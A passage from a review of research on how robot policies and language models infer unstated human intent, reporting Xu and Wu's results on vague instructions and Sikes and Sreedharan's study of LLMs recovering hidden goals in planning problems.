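People implied some details, which a listener had to work out from the scene. As tasks grew, people replaced lists of steps with rules such as putting all the black objects in the bin. When a task had an obvious purpose, such as clearing a work surface, 55% of the instructions gave the purpose instead of the actions.

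Xu and Wu then tested three robot policies on 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts for each task and instruction. They used generated instructions to vary one feature at a time. The wording was realistic: a separate group of people shown matched pairs picked out the human-written instruction only 52.8% of the time. The next table gives the results for π₀.₅, the most successful of the three policies. All of these instructions had a separate clause for each step.

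| Form of the instruction | Success |
|---|---|
| Action, objects and destinations all stated | 38.0% |
| Objects and destinations described in terms of the scene | 35.2% |
| Desired outcome stated, but not the action | 33.5% |
| Action stated, but objects and destinations left out | 26.9% |
| Only the intent stated, with objects named | 22.8% |
| Only the intent stated, with objects left out | 18.8% |

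The robot's success fell only slightly when instructions used descriptions it could resolve by looking, or left out an action that followed from the outcome. Stating only the intent cut success from 38.0% to 22.8%, even though the wording still named the objects and separated the steps. People's own requests for long tasks are often less explicit than this wording. On tasks with several steps, π₀.₅ succeeded in 23.5% of attempts with full instructions. It succeeded in 2.9%, on a slightly smaller set of tasks, when given only a collective statement of intent that named no objects.

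The other policies showed the same pattern. One of them, Cosmos3-Edge, predicts future video along with its actions, and its score fell from 33.0% to 19.5% when the instruction gave only the intent. The ability to predict video evidently isn't enough for a robot to work out what someone wants.

Some of the failures were not caused by misunderstanding the request. When Xu and Wu gave π₀-FAST fully specified steps one at a time instead of all at once, success on the longer tasks rose from 8.2% to 19.5%, although the information was the same. The scoring may also exaggerate how much vague requests reduce success. A robot told that someone wants the table cleared could reasonably put the banana in a bin, but this counts as a failure if the task was to put it in the bowl. A trial in which people carried out the same requests would show how much of the drop in success better interpretation could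 prevent.

The study also doesn't isolate the reasoning in the mug example. A robot asked to make room on the table mostly needs to know what people do with tables, and only sometimes needs to infer why the speaker chose those words over others.

### Language models and hidden goals

Language models contain a good deal of information about tables, so they are obvious candidates for recovering goals that a person leaves unstated. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether they could do this. The problems came from planning competitions and used formal symbols instead of everyday requests. In each problem, the human had two to six goals, and the instructions given to the robot left out at least one.

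The model also received the human's plan, which was the main clue. In one problem about planetary rovers, the plan included calibrating a camera for a target that didn't appear in the stated goals, which suggested that the human wanted a picture of it. But the human had false beliefs about the starting situation, so the plan might not work. The model had to list all the human's goals and nothing else.

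None of the models asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence of how they usually behave, because the prompt told them to name the goals. Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to ask questions, and another language model that knew the true goals answered the questions. The table shows how often the two models that completed the most problems listed exactly the right goals.

| Type of problem | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
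|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog (deliveries) | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Some runs timed out, so each figure covers between 61 and 100 problems. Asking questions clearly helped on the blocks problems. Elsewhere it made little difference or coincided with worse results, even though the answers often listed the goals. Some answers contained mistakes. After the answers, about 36% of Qwen's lists included added goals that the human didn't have, up from 11%.

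These were open models with 26 and 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do much better. The symbols also removed most of the everyday knowledge that helps people guess what others want. Even so, the results show that a model can have good written evidence of a person's goals and still draw the wrong conclusion.

### Which systems make the inference

Words are better evidence than a snapshot because a speaker has to choose them, but the listener still has to infer what that choice implies. RLSP and its successor come closest to making this kind of inference explicitly, since they infer what someone must have wanted from the state in which that person left the world. However, they learn from the state of a room rather than from words, and have worked only in grid worlds and simulated bodies. Jeon and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which interpreting instructions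 pragmatically improved performance.

The latent planners described so far don't compare what a person supplied with what she could have supplied instead. The Grounded World Model can identify the tool used to clean shoes, but it does so by matching the description to the scene. SG-CoT generates a question about a missing object when its search finds nothing, which is useful but doesn't require inferring why the owner left something out. The robot policies that Xu and Wu tested recovered some unstated intent without a separate step to infer it.

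If a planner represents objects separately, a designer could add a language model that uses the request, the photograph and a view of the room to give each object a weight in the planning cost. If the owner said "tidy up like this, but don't bother with the towel", the model would set the towel's weight to zero. But if the model invented goals as often as Qwen did, the planner would pursue those too, so the owner would need to see the list of goals before the robot moved.
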